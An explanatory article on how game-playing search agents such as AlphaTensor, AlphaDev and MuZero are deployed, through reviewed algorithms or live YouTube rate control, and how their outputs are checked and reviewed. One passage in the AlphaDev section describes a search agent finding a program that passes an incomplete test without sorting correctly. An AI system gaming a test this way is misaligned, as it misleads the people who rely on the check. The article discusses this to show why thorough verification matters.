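# Handing over an algorithm or acting in production: two ways to deploy search agents that came from games

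## What are the two ways of using a search agent that came from games?

DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, became widely known in 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Two successors, AlphaZero (2017) and MuZero (2019), each learned several games without studying human play. These programs are search agents, which learn by trial and error to pick moves and usually explore many possible continuations before choosing one. In 2022 and 2023 DeepMind published three practical applications of these agents. Two, AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, produce algorithms that people can read and test before anyone relies on them. The third puts a trained network inside YouTube's video processing, where it sets the compression of each frame without anyone approving the individual settings.

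### How AlphaZero and MuZero choose a move

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a board position $s$ and returns a list of probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a number $v$. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write this as $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$ in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The list $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for every possible move, as a first guess at what to play. This output is called the policy, the rule that maps a situation to a choice. The number $v$, called the value, estimates how the game will end from that position, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win.

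First guesses are often wrong, so AlphaZero looks ahead before it moves. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a path down the tree. At every step it favours moves that the policy rates as likely, that have led to good values so far, and that earlier simulations have rarely visited. The network then estimates the value of the final position, and the search includes that estimate in the running average of every move on the path.

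Suppose the policy gives a capture 60 percent and a quiet retreat 5 percent. Early simulations mostly follow the capture. If the positions after it turn out badly, its average value falls and more simulations try the retreat. If the retreat continues to do well, it gets most of the visits, and in a match AlphaZero plays the most visited move. In training, Silver and colleagues allowed 800 simulations per move. The policy makes the search very selective. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games.

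Training starts from random play. The program plays both sides of a game, records the result $z$, and then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result. The second pulls the policy towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. (The last term just keeps the network's weights small.) The policy gradually learns what the search found, so later searches start from a better guess. For chess, this took 44 million games, played in nine hours on more than 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

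The method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. A practical application therefore reuses the training method but none of the skill at chess, and somebody has to supply a new game and run the training again.

AlphaZero also needs the rules of the game, which its programmers supply as code. The search uses that code to work out the position after each imagined move, to detect the end of the game and to score it. The rules of chess are easy to supply, but many practical systems have no such rules to write down. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules. One part of its network turns what the agent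 observes, such as a board or a screen, into a block of numbers called a hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and a hypothetical move and returns the next hidden state, together with any immediate reward. A third part computes a policy and a value from each hidden state, much as AlphaZero's network does from a board. The tree search then runs entirely on hidden states.

Those hidden states don't have to resemble the board, because the system is trained only to make the policies, values and rewards computed from them accurate. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) point out in *MuZero* that knowing an umbrella keeps you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of the raindrops. Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and it set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games.

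The same experiments showed that a trained network can sometimes do without search. On the Atari games, MuZero still played well with a single simulation per move, which in effect means choosing moves by the policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues think this suggests that the policy had learned most of the benefit of searching by the end of training. In Go, however, MuZero kept getting considerably stronger with more search time.

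### Turning a practical problem into a one-player game

Neither program strictly needs an opponent. Whoever sets up the problem has to specify what the agent observes at each step (the state), what it may do next (the moves) and how good the result is (the score). The agent can then play the problem repeatedly, as it would play chess, with a score instead of a win or a loss. The practical applications all have this form.

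*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, which searches for more efficient ways to multiply matrices, the rectangular tables of numbers that computer graphics and neural networks depend on. Its output is a list of formulas. For multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one, it found a method that uses 76 multiplications, where the best earlier method took 80.

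*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, which searches for short programs written in a processor's own low-level instructions. AlphaDev found faster routines for sorting very short lists. DeepMind's researchers translated some of them into C++ and submitted them for review, and the routines were added to libc++, the C++ standard library of the LLVM compiler project.

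The YouTube system handles rate control, which means deciding how many bits a video encoder gives each frame. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, trained MuZero to pick a quantization parameter (QP) for every frame. In VP9, the QP ranges from 0 to 255, and a higher number means stronger compression, fewer bits and a poorer picture. Fortune (2022) called the use on YouTube MuZero's first full-scale business application.

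| System | State | Move | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | the part of the calculation that remains | one more multiplication | a penalty for every move |
| AlphaDev | the program so far and its effect on the processor's memory | one more instruction | correctness and speed |
| MuZero rate controller | statistics on the video and on the frames already encoded | the QP of the next frame | win or loss against its own past results |

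AlphaTensor and AlphaDev build on AlphaZero because their games have exact rules. A computer can work out precisely what remains of a calculation after one more multiplication, or what a processor's memory holds after one more instruction. Mandhane and colleagues describe a video encoder as a black box without an explicit equation, and MuZero suits that case because it learns a model. The choice of algorithm doesn't determine how an agent is deployed. A MuZero agent could search for code in a laboratory, and an AlphaZero agent could make decisions in production wherever someone had an exact simulator. People decide how the output will be used when they build the system around the agent.

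### Where the human decision falls

An artifact is a fixed object that a search produces, such as a formula or a piece of code, and that people can inspect before use. In *artifact-producing deployment* the system hands over an artifact, which has effects only after someone separately decides to adopt it. In *online-acting deployment* the system's choices take effect in a running service without a human decision on each one. ("Online" here means "while the service runs" and has nothing to do with the internet.)

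A system's mode depends on whether a person decides whether to use each output after the agent produces it and before it takes effect. AlphaDev's output is a program. If the reviewers of libc++ had rejected it, the faster sort would have remained a result in a journal. AlphaTensor's formulas likewise have no effect until a programmer uses them.

The rate controller outputs one number, the QP, for each frame. People measured the network's performance before deciding to install it, but they don't approve each QP it chooses. That would be impossible, because a ten-minute video at 30 frames a second has 18,000 frames and rate control has to be quick. The need for speed is also why Mandhane and colleagues left the tree search out of their evaluation and used the QP to which the policy gave the highest probability.

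One might object that the trained network is itself an artifact, a file of fixed numbers that somebody tested and then adopted. That is true, and the classification does depend on what one counts as the output. Still, there are decent grounds for counting the QPs. AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items has 17 instructions, and a programmer can follow each of them; nobody can read a neural network's weights in that way. And although a sorting routine also meets new data, a tester can run it on every possible ordering of three items, whereas nobody can run the controller on every video that people will ever upload. (Reviewed code that itself goes on to make live decisions is a harder case, since it has features of both modes.)

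DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) describes a launch on "a portion of YouTube's live traffic" that reduced bitrate, the number of bits a video needs, by an average of 4 percent. In software engineering, live traffic is the real work that a production service handles, as opposed to test data. Here it means videos that YouTube processed in production, not live broadcasts.

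DeepMind doesn't say so explicitly, but the technical details strongly suggest that the controller, which acts online in the sense defined above, works on recordings before anyone watches the encoded video. Mandhane and colleagues used an encoding mode that goes through each video twice. The first pass gathers statistics on every frame, then the controller chooses QPs during the second. This mode wouldn't work for a live football match, because the first pass would need frames that don't exist yet. The mode is popular for video on demand, and the announcement refers to videos that people upload to the platform.

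### Review gates, staged releases and rollbacks

Software companies had ways of catching faulty changes long before any of these agents existed. Suppose a programmer rewrites the code that decides when a calendar app's reminders go off. Before the new code reaches users, a colleague reads it and an automatic test suite runs it, and either can block it. This is a review gate, a point at which a person or an independent check can refuse an output before it takes effect.

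The company then sends the new version to 1 percent of its users, waits a few days, and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong, which is called a staged release. When the release reaches 10 percent of users, travellers start to complain that their reminders arrive an hour late, because the new code mishandles time zones. The company can restore the earlier version, which is called a rollback, and does so, but this doesn't help travellers who have already missed their trains.

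A review gate can be automatic; for example, an encoder could reject any QP outside the permitted range. The system would still be acting online, because the test for the deployment mode is specifically about a human decision. A system that acts online can also be launched cautiously. DeepMind's phrase "a portion" fits a staged release, although the announcement does not explain how DeepMind and YouTube would widen or reverse the launch.

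Three factors matter when comparing the two modes. The first is who or what can reject an output before it takes effect, and what information is available to that person or check. The second is how quickly people can undo a fault once they find it, since even a good check will miss some. This depends on where the faulty output has gone. A company can replace software on its own servers much more easily than it can recall code that strangers have copied into their products. The third is how many times an output is used, since a small error does more harm the more often it recurs.

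A QP affects one frame and any later frames that the encoder builds from it, whereas an adopted sorting routine runs wherever programs call it. Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that programs call AlphaDev's routines trillions of times a day.

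## How do AlphaTensor and AlphaDev find an algorithm, and how can it be checked?

Before adopting an algorithm from a search agent, someone has to check that it gives the right answers. This takes a short whole-number calculation for AlphaTensor's formulas and at most 541 test runs for AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four or five items. Neither check relies on the neural network that proposed the algorithm. The checks establish only correctness, so a programmer also needs to know how fast the algorithm runs and, for matrix multiplication, how much accuracy it loses to rounding.

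### The multiplication tensor and the TensorGame

Take two 2×2 matrices $A$ and $B$ with product $C$. The schoolbook rule is

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11} &= a_{11}b_{11} + a_{12}b_{21} & c_{12} &= a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}\\
c_{21} &= a_{21}b_{11} + a_{22}b_{21} & c_{22} &= a_{21}b_{12} + a_{22}b_{22}
\end{aligned}$$

and it takes eight multiplications. AlphaTensor starts from a table of this rule, the multiplication tensor. A tensor, for this purpose, is a block of numbers with three directions, where a matrix has two. One direction lists the four entries of $A$, another the four entries of $B$, and the last the four entries of $C$, which makes 64 cells. A cell holds a 1 if the rule adds that particular product to that particular output, and a 0 otherwise. The cell for $(a_{11}, b_{12}, c_{12})$ holds a 1, because $a_{11}b_{12}$ is part of $c_{12}$. There are eight 1s in all, one for each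 multiplication.

This block is the starting position of TensorGame, the one-player game that Fawzi and colleagues designed. Each move stands for one multiplication of a combination of entries of $A$ by a combination of entries of $B$, with the product added to some of the outputs. The player describes the move with three lists of coefficients. The list $\mathbf{u}$ gives the combination of entries of $A$, $\mathbf{v}$ gives the combination of entries of $B$, and $\mathbf{w}$ gives the outputs that receive the product. The game then subtracts $u_i v_j w_k$ from every cell $(i, j, k)$ and ends when all the cells are 0.

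In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to finish in seven moves instead of eight:

$$\begin{aligned}
m_1 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & m_2 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
m_3 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & m_4 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\
m_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & m_6 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})\\
m_7 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12}) & &
\end{aligned}$$

$$\begin{aligned}
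c_{11} &= m_5+m_4-m_2+m_6 & c_{12} &= m_1+m_2\\
c_{21} &= m_3+m_6 & c_{22} &= m_5+m_7+m_1-m_3
\end{aligned}$$

Play $m_1$ first. It goes into $c_{12}$ and $c_{22}$, so it changes four cells. It clears the 1 at $(a_{11}, b_{12}, c_{12})$, as intended, but it also puts unwanted numbers into three cells that were empty. The board now has ten non-zero cells, two more than at the start. (This is part of what makes the game hard: a good move can make the position look worse.) Now play $m_2$, which the scheme adds to $c_{12}$ and subtracts from $c_{11}$. Two non-zero cells remained under $c_{12}$, and this move clears both. In ordinary algebra, the same two steps read

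$$m_1 + m_2 = a_{11}b_{12} - a_{11}b_{22} + a_{11}b_{22} + a_{12}b_{22} = a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22},$$

which is exactly what the schoolbook rule requires for $c_{12}$. The other outputs work in the same way, with more cancellation. The formula for $c_{11}$ expands to twelve products, and ten of them cancel in pairs.

Each cell therefore counts how many times a product still has to be added to an output. When every cell is 0, the outputs contain exactly the products they need, whatever numbers are in the matrices. The list of moves in a finished game is the algorithm, and reaching all zeros proves that it is correct.

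Saving one multiplication in eight is worthwhile because the entries can be matrices. If a programmer cuts two large matrices into four blocks each, Strassen's formulas still hold with blocks in place of numbers, since no step swaps the order of two factors. The same formulas can then compute each of the seven block products. For 4×4 matrices this gives 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64, and for large $N$×$N$ matrices the work grows roughly as $N^{2.81}$ instead of $N^3$. Strassen's method needs more additions than the schoolbook rule, but adding two large blocks is far less work than multiplying them.

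### How AlphaTensor plays

AlphaTensor loses one point per move, so the scheme with the fewest multiplications gets the best score. If it reaches the move limit with cells still to clear, it also loses points equal to the estimated number of moves needed to clear them, so it gains no advantage by using up its moves without finishing.

The main difficulty is the number of possible moves. A chess or Go player has at most a few hundred to choose from. TensorGame has more than $10^{12}$ in most interesting cases, even though Fawzi and colleagues allow only a few integers, such as −2 to 2, as coefficients. AlphaTensor can't list every move, so its network proposes a small sample of promising ones and the tree search considers only those.

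The researchers also gave the agent worked examples. Finding a short solution for a given tensor is hard, but it is easy to make a tensor with a known solution by choosing random moves and adding up everything they would subtract. AlphaTensor trained on five million of these examples alongside its own games. The researchers also rewrote the starting position in about 100,000 different coordinate systems, which gave the agent many attempts at mathematically the same puzzle. In ordinary arithmetic, the full system found 4×4 schemes with 49 multiplications. Fawzi and colleagues report that it reached only 58 without the change of coordinates and only 64, the schoolbook number, without the worked examples.

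AlphaTensor also changes how AlphaZero evaluates positions. AlphaZero uses the average expected result, whereas AlphaTensor uses an optimistic estimate, the average of roughly the best quarter of the range of results its network predicts. This makes sense only because the search takes place in a laboratory, where a thousand failed games use up only computing time and are worthwhile if the next one sets a record. Such optimism would be hard to justify for an agent whose every attempt took effect in a running service.

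An algorithm's correctness doesn't depend on how it was found, so anyone can check it from the list of moves alone. For the scheme that multiplies a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one, the tensor has 20 × 25 × 20 = 10,000 cells, of which 100 should hold a 1 and the rest 0. A short program can add up the contributions of the scheme's 76 moves to each cell and compare the totals with the target. The numbers are small integers, so the check involves no rounding, and a match proves the scheme correct for all matrices of that size.

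### The records and how long they lasted

Some of AlphaTensor's best-known results hold only in mod-2 arithmetic, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In this arithmetic, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications. According to Fawzi and colleagues, this was the first improvement on Strassen's 49 for that case in 50 years. It also reduced the count for 5×5 matrices to 96, down from the previous best of 98. The 76-multiplication scheme, however, works in ordinary arithmetic. The researchers then used the small schemes as building blocks for larger ones and improved the best known counts for more than 70 sizes, with dimensions up to 12.

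The mod-2 results don't automatically carry over to ordinary numbers. Two leftover copies of the same product cancel in mod-2 arithmetic, because $x + x = 0$, but they add up to $2x$ in ordinary arithmetic. Changing a sign sometimes fixes this by turning $x + x$ into $x - x$. Fawzi and colleagues therefore used a SAT solver, a program that settles logical yes-or-no problems, to check their 47- and 96-multiplication schemes, and proved that no choice of signs would make these schemes work in ordinary arithmetic. Other schemes with the same number of multiplications might still work.

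In October 2022, within a week of AlphaTensor's publication, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer beat its 5×5 record by posting a mod-2 scheme with 95 multiplications. In 2025 Moosbauer and Michael Poole reduced the 5×5 count to 93 with a scheme that also works outside mod-2 arithmetic. The same year AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system in which language models write and revise code, found a 4×4 scheme with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers. AlphaTensor's counts are therefore best quoted as records from October 2022, some of which had been beaten by 2026.

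An older scheme with 96 multiplications is still a correct way to multiply 5×5 matrices in mod-2 arithmetic, but it is no longer the shortest. For 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor didn't beat 49 multiplications, but it found over 14,000 essentially different schemes of that length. Before that, mathematicians knew only the one that comes from using Strassen's method twice. The variety turned out to be useful because schemes with the same number of multiplications can differ in speed and accuracy.

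### Speed on real chips

The number of multiplications is only a rough guide to running time. Additions and moving data also take time, and the compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) can merge some operations but not others. In a separate experiment, Fawzi and colleagues added measured running time to the score. Whenever AlphaTensor completed a correct scheme, a server ran it on the target chip and timed it against Strassen's method. The researchers weighted the score so that a 10 percent gain in speed over Strassen's method counted the same as saving half a multiplication.

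The researchers used AlphaTensor to tune schemes for two chips, an Nvidia V100 graphics processor and Google's TPU v2, a processor designed for machine learning. They tested the schemes by multiplying matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, each cut into 16 blocks. On the TPU, AlphaTensor's scheme ran 10.3 percent faster than standard multiplication, compared with 6.6 percent for Strassen's method. At 16,384 rows and columns, the same scheme was 11.2 percent faster than standard multiplication, and one tuned for the larger size was 13.5 percent faster. The fast schemes used the same number of multiplications as Strassen's method and more additions, but the compiler could combine their steps more efficiently. A scheme tuned for one chip did less well on the other.

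These figures are measurements, so they have to be checked differently from the algebra. When Fawzi and colleagues timed a single algorithm repeatedly using standard benchmarking practice, its apparent advantage over Strassen's method ranged from 4 to 11.6 percent, mainly because the graphics processor changed its clock speed during the tests. So they timed the new scheme and Strassen's method in alternation and compared the ratios. They also left out the time for splitting the matrices into blocks and reassembling them, because a hand-written version could do those steps in almost no time. That assumption is reasonable for an expert implementation, which someone would still have to write.

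The researchers published the algorithms for anyone to download. They did not report in their paper that any numerical library had adopted one, and it is unclear whether any widely used library has done so since.

### What the proof leaves out

A completed TensorGame proves an identity that holds for exact numbers. Computers usually round numbers to a limited number of digits, so two formulas that are equal in algebra can give different results.

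Strassen's scheme shows how. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits, and let both $A$ and $B$ have 1 and 1,000 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The correct value of $c_{11}$ is 1, and the schoolbook rule gives exactly that. Strassen's formula goes through $m_5 = 1{,}001 \times 1{,}001 = 1{,}002{,}001$, which the computer rounds to 1,002,000. The other terms are $m_4 = -1{,}000{,}000$, $m_2 = 1{,}000$ and $m_6 = -1{,}000$. So the computer gets

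$$c_{11} = 1{,}002{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000 - 1{,}000 - 1{,}000 = 0.$$

The scheme adds large products that should cancel to leave a small number, but that number was in the digits that the computer dropped. The resulting error of 1 is tiny relative to the largest entry of the product matrix, 1,000,000, but it is 100 percent of the correct value of $c_{11}$. All fast schemes of this kind are stable in the sense that the error stays small relative to the largest entries, but small entries can still have large relative errors.

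Mathematicians summarise the risk with a growth factor $\gamma$. The worst-case error for $n$×$n$ matrices is proportional to the machine precision, the size of the entries and $n^{\log_2 \gamma}$, so each doubling of $n$ multiplies the last term by $\gamma$. Strassen's scheme has $\gamma = 12$, and applying it twice, as in the 4×4 case, gives a stability factor of 12 × 12 = 144. Fawzi and colleagues found values from 136 to 1,046 for the 4×4 schemes that AlphaTensor discovered, where lower is better. One scheme therefore had a slightly better error bound than Strassen's, while others had bounds up to about seven times worse, although all were algebraically correct and used 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor's score did not measure accuracy, so it found the better scheme by chance. The researchers suggest that a future version could optimise for numerical stability.

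Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *Towards automated generation of fast and accurate algorithms for recursive matrix multiplication*, start from a known scheme and look for more accurate versions with the same number of multiplications. Their method uses the identity $AB = (AV)(V^{-1}B)$, which holds for any invertible matrix $V$. One can transform the inputs, apply Strassen's scheme to the results, and merge the transformation into the formulas, which gives a new scheme with different coefficients. Every seven-multiplication scheme for 2×2 matrices comes from Strassen's by changes of this kind, so a computer can search the whole family for the scheme with the smallest rounding error.

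Dumas and colleagues use a slightly different growth factor, which is 14.83 for Strassen's scheme and 8 for the ordinary method. Their best version reaches 12.07, and they prove that no scheme with seven multiplications can get below 11.75, so saving a multiplication always means losing some accuracy. In their experiments, with matrices of up to 512 rows, the errors were about ten times smaller than with Strassen's original formulas and fairly close to those of the ordinary method. They work through Strassen's scheme and a family of schemes by Smirnov for larger matrices, but not AlphaTensor's schemes.

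For deployment, it matters that someone can do this analysis on paper before any program uses the scheme. They can check a list of coefficients for properties that its designers never included in the score.

### AlphaDev's assembly game

AlphaDev writes its programs in assembly code, the human-readable form of a processor's instructions. A typical instruction loads a number from memory into a register (one of the few storage slots inside the processor), copies a number from one register to another, compares two registers, or stores a result in memory. A conditional copy copies a value only if the latest comparison had a particular outcome.

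Mankowitz and colleagues call the game AssemblyGame. After each new instruction, the game runs the unfinished program on a set of test lists, shows the agent what the registers and memory contain for each list, and rewards outputs that match the correctly sorted lists. One wrong instruction can make an otherwise correct program fail, so good and bad positions can look very similar.

AlphaDev's score accounts for speed in one of two ways. For routines that sort a fixed number of items, the game penalises length, because Mankowitz and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between the number of instructions and the running time. The correlation disappears for routines that accept lists of different lengths and so contain branches, points where the program jumps to different instructions depending on a condition. Among programs that sort up to five items, the longer ones tended to be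 faster. For these routines, the researchers measured running time on real machines. Because measuring is slow, AlphaDev learned to predict the time, and fewer than 0.002 percent of the programs it generated had to be measured.

The smallest case, sorting three items, shows what AlphaDev discovered. The best human method is a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparators that each put two values in order. Three comparators are enough for three items. The resulting program has 18 instructions. Three load the items, three store the results, and each comparator takes four: a comparison, a copy that saves one value, and two conditional copies.

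Take the list 8, 9, 7, and let $A$ be the first item.

1. The first comparator orders the other two items. Let $B$ be the smaller and $C$ the larger, so $B = 7$ and $C = 9$.
2. The second compares $A$ with $C$. The larger of them, 9, is the largest of all three and goes to the last place. The smaller, $\min(A, C) = 8$, stays in a register.
3. The third compares $\min(A, C)$ with $B$ and puts 7 first and 8 in the middle. It needs its own safety copy, because each of the two values might end up in either place.

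In the third step, AlphaDev's program instead compares $B$ with the original $A$, which is still in its register. If $A$ is no larger than $B$, $A$ comes first and $B$ goes in the middle. If $A$ is larger, as here, $B$ comes first and $\min(A, C)$ goes in the middle. All the values the program might need are already in separate registers, so it doesn't need the last safety copy. It has 17 instructions.

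The program computes the smallest item as $\min(A, B)$ instead of $\min(A, B, C)$. This works only because the first comparator has ensured that $B \le C$. The last steps of the routine, run on their own with $A = 3$, $B = 2$, $C = 1$, would return 2 as the smallest item instead of 1. Mankowitz and colleagues call this shortcut the AlphaDev swap move. AlphaDev also shortened the routine for five items from 46 instructions to 42. For four items, it only matched the 28 instructions of the human version.

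### Why 13 tests are enough for three items

Tests usually can't prove that a program is correct, because there are too many possible inputs. Three 32-bit integers can take about $8 \times 10^{28}$ combinations of values. But AlphaDev's fixed-length routines only compare and copy values. They never add to a value or check it against a constant such as 100, so a complete test is possible.

The lists 8, 9, 7 and 200, 3000, −4 have the same order pattern, with the middle value first, then the largest, then the smallest. The program's first comparison therefore has the same outcome for both lists, so it makes the same conditional copies and leaves corresponding items in the same registers. The next comparison then also has the same outcome, as does every later one. If the program sorts one of these lists, it must sort the other, so one test for each order pattern covers every possible input.

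Three different values can appear in six orders. Ties add seven patterns: two of the three items can be equal in three ways, the third item can be larger or smaller than the equal pair, and all three can be equal. That makes 13. In general, the number of patterns for $N$ items is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} S(N,k)\,k!$$

where $S(N,k)$ is the number of ways to divide the items into $k$ groups of equal value, and $k!$ counts the orders in which the groups can come. For three items this is 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 13. For four it is 75, and for five 541. Ties need tests of their own because "less than" and "less than or equal to" are different conditions for a conditional copy, and a program can go wrong only where two items are equal.

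The game ran candidate programs on all these patterns during training. Mankowitz and colleagues also published the finished assembly programs with exhaustive tests, so others can repeat the check.

Testing an assembly program only on lists of 0s and 1s is not enough to show that it sorts correctly. It is enough for sorting networks. By the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort every list of numbers, so four items would need 16 tests instead of 75. But Mankowitz and colleagues show that the principle fails for assembly programs, giving one that sorts all 16 lists of 0s and 1s and fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. It has 26 instructions, two fewer than the best correct program they report for four items, so with the smaller test it would have looked like a new record. A search agent rewarded for passing a test will tend to find whatever passes, so an unnoticed gap in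 the test is more dangerous than it would be with a human programmer.

The researchers wanted a faster test for longer lists, because the number of patterns to check rises to 4,683 for six items and 545,835 for eight. They worked out which conditional copies break the 0-1 principle, banned them from the game, and proved that lists of 0s and 1s are enough to test the remaining programs. With this restriction, a later version of AlphaDev saved three instructions for six items, two for seven and one for eight.

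Some of AlphaDev's routines can't be checked this completely. Mankowitz and colleagues also used it on a routine that decodes numbers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending data. The new routine ran about three times as fast as the human one on single values. AlphaDev's reward for correctness came from 80 examples chosen to cover common uses. Because the decoder does arithmetic on its input, the argument from order patterns doesn't apply, and 80 correct answers are good evidence that the routine is correct but don't prove it.

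### How much faster the sorting routines are

Mankowitz and colleagues report speed gains for the C++ versions that went into libc++, which sort three, four or five items. The gains are up to 70 percent for lists of five items and about 1.7 percent for lists of more than 250,000. Long lists gain much less because a sorting program splits them into smaller and smaller pieces and uses the short routines only at the end, so other code does most of the work.

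The results vary with the processor and the type of number. The table gives the change in running time compared with the old library code, as measured by Mankowitz and colleagues. A minus sign means the new code is faster.

| Type of number | Items in the list | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit integers | 5 | −71% | −61% | −70% |
| 32-bit integers | 262,144 | −1.0% | −1.7% | no clear change |
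| 64-bit integers | 5 | −71% | −59% | −74% |
| 64-bit integers | 262,144 | −1.3% | −0.5% | −2.8% |
| numbers with a decimal point (floats) | 5 | −71% | −59% | −79% |
| numbers with a decimal point (floats) | 262,144 | +1.2% | −1.6% | −0.8% |

For long lists, a gain of 1.7 percent is closer to the top of the range than to a typical result, and the new code is slightly slower on one combination of processor and number type.

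The swap move can't explain most of the 70 percent either, because it saves only one instruction in 18, or less than 6 percent. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the swap move and the absence of branches in the new code. When a program reaches a branch, a modern processor predicts which way it will go and starts work in advance. It loses time when the prediction is wrong, which happens often on unsorted data. Conditional copies avoid this problem, and human programmers already knew that sorting networks could use them. So a good part of the improvement came from replacing the old library code with a known type of program, and a smaller part came from what AlphaDev discovered about that type.

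Other methods can find equally short programs. For comparison, the researchers adapted an established technique that makes random changes to a program and tends to keep the improvements. It did clearly worse than AlphaDev when it started from nothing. When it started from a near-optimal human-written program, it matched AlphaDev's program lengths for three, four and five items and used less computing power. AlphaDev kept its advantage on the routines with branches, where length is a poor guide to speed.

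For three items, the researchers also searched the possible programs by brute force, about $10^{32}$ before shortcuts, and established after more than three days that none with fewer than 17 instructions works. This result holds only for the instructions that AssemblyGame allows. Some processors can return the smaller or the larger of two numbers in a single step, which reduces a comparator from four instructions to three and even the ordinary sorting network for three items to 15. In July 2023, a month after AlphaDev's publication, the programmer Cassio Neri posted a paper, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, presenting a rival routine for three items.

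## What did human reviewers examine before AlphaDev's code entered the C++ library?

AlphaDev's sorting routines entered libc++ through an ordinary code review. From January to April 2022, three libc++ developers asked when the new code would be faster, which data it should be used on and whether the tests would catch a mistake. Their questions led to narrower use of the routines and better tests. Reviewers can still miss faults, and a review process that took ten weeks for one change may not work for thousands of changes.

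### The patch and its translation into C++

Marco Gelmi, who worked at Google, proposed new code for the part of std::sort that handles lists of three, four and five items in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Gelmi, 2022). The proposal was patch D118029 (a patch is a file that lists the lines to add and remove). Gelmi stated that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) had generated the functions, but his description didn't mention AlphaDev by name. The reviewers had to judge the code without DeepMind's paper on AlphaDev, which was published in June 2023, 14 months after the patch went in.

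The C++ translation of AlphaDev's assembly code has two building blocks. One sorts two values. The other sorts three values when the last two are already in order, using AlphaDev's shortcut, the swap move.

The routine for three items uses each block once, and the one for five uses each three times. The routine for four items uses only the simple block, five times, which makes it an ordinary sorting network. That fits with AlphaDev finding no program for four items shorter than the human one.

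In the C++ translation, the compiler chooses the exact instructions. A programmer can write "take this value if the comparison is true, otherwise that one", and the compiler decides whether to use a conditional copy or a branch. Gelmi confirmed during the review that the new code was meant to produce conditional copies, but Klauser (2022), a libc++ developer commenting on the patch, saw no way to force Clang, LLVM's own compiler, to produce them. The library therefore contains AlphaDev's procedure, but each user's compiler generates the instructions, and a different compiler could produce a slower routine that still sorts correctly.

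### Weak results for four items

Gelmi supplied timings from Intel Skylake, ARM and AMD processors. The timings showed improvements for random integers, but on 26 January Klauser pointed out that the results for lists of four were "generally pretty bad". He added that he hadn't yet looked closely at the logic.

Seven minutes later O'Dwyer (2022), another reviewer, replied that he had noticed the same thing and didn't mind, because he thought gaining speed on large lists was worth losing some on unrealistically small ones. He also wrote that he had not really reviewed the code and had "just glanced briefly". He wrote this 72 days before the patch went in and came back in February with two detailed sets of objections, so the remark doesn't show that the review as a whole was careless.

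Gelmi traced the weak results to the benchmark. The new code was very good on lists of four in random order. It did badly in tests that repeatedly sorted the same arrangement, because the processor soon predicted every branch in the old code correctly, which removed that code's main disadvantage. Gelmi suspected that real programs rarely sort data like this. That is plausible, but the benchmark alone can't confirm it.

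### Which data should use the new code?

The first version of the patch applied only to whole numbers. Klauser asked why, since the code looked useful for numbers with a decimal point too, and Gelmi extended it to all ordinary number types. Klauser then suggested including small compound values, such as a number that may be missing. Gelmi tried this on an ARM processor and found the new code 2 percent slower for three items and about 14 percent slower for four and five. He thought this was because the compiler did not produce conditional copies for such values. The final patch leaves compound values out.

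On 24 February O'Dwyer asked a more general question, whether the patch would slow down sorts with complicated comparison rules. A programmer can give std::sort a custom rule, a function that decides which of two items comes first. Comparing two integers takes almost no time, but a custom rule might have to look up two customer records and compare their names.

It might, because the old code stops comparing once the order is established, whereas the new code always makes every comparison. The comparison counts for the old code come from comments in the library's source, and those for the new code follow from the patch.

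| Items | Comparisons, old code | Comparisons, new code |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 to 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 to 10 | 9 |

If five items are already in order, the old code needs four comparisons and the new code needs nine. Avoiding branches can easily make up for the extra work when the items are integers, but comparing two customer records could require a lookup in each, so five more comparisons could mean ten more lookups.

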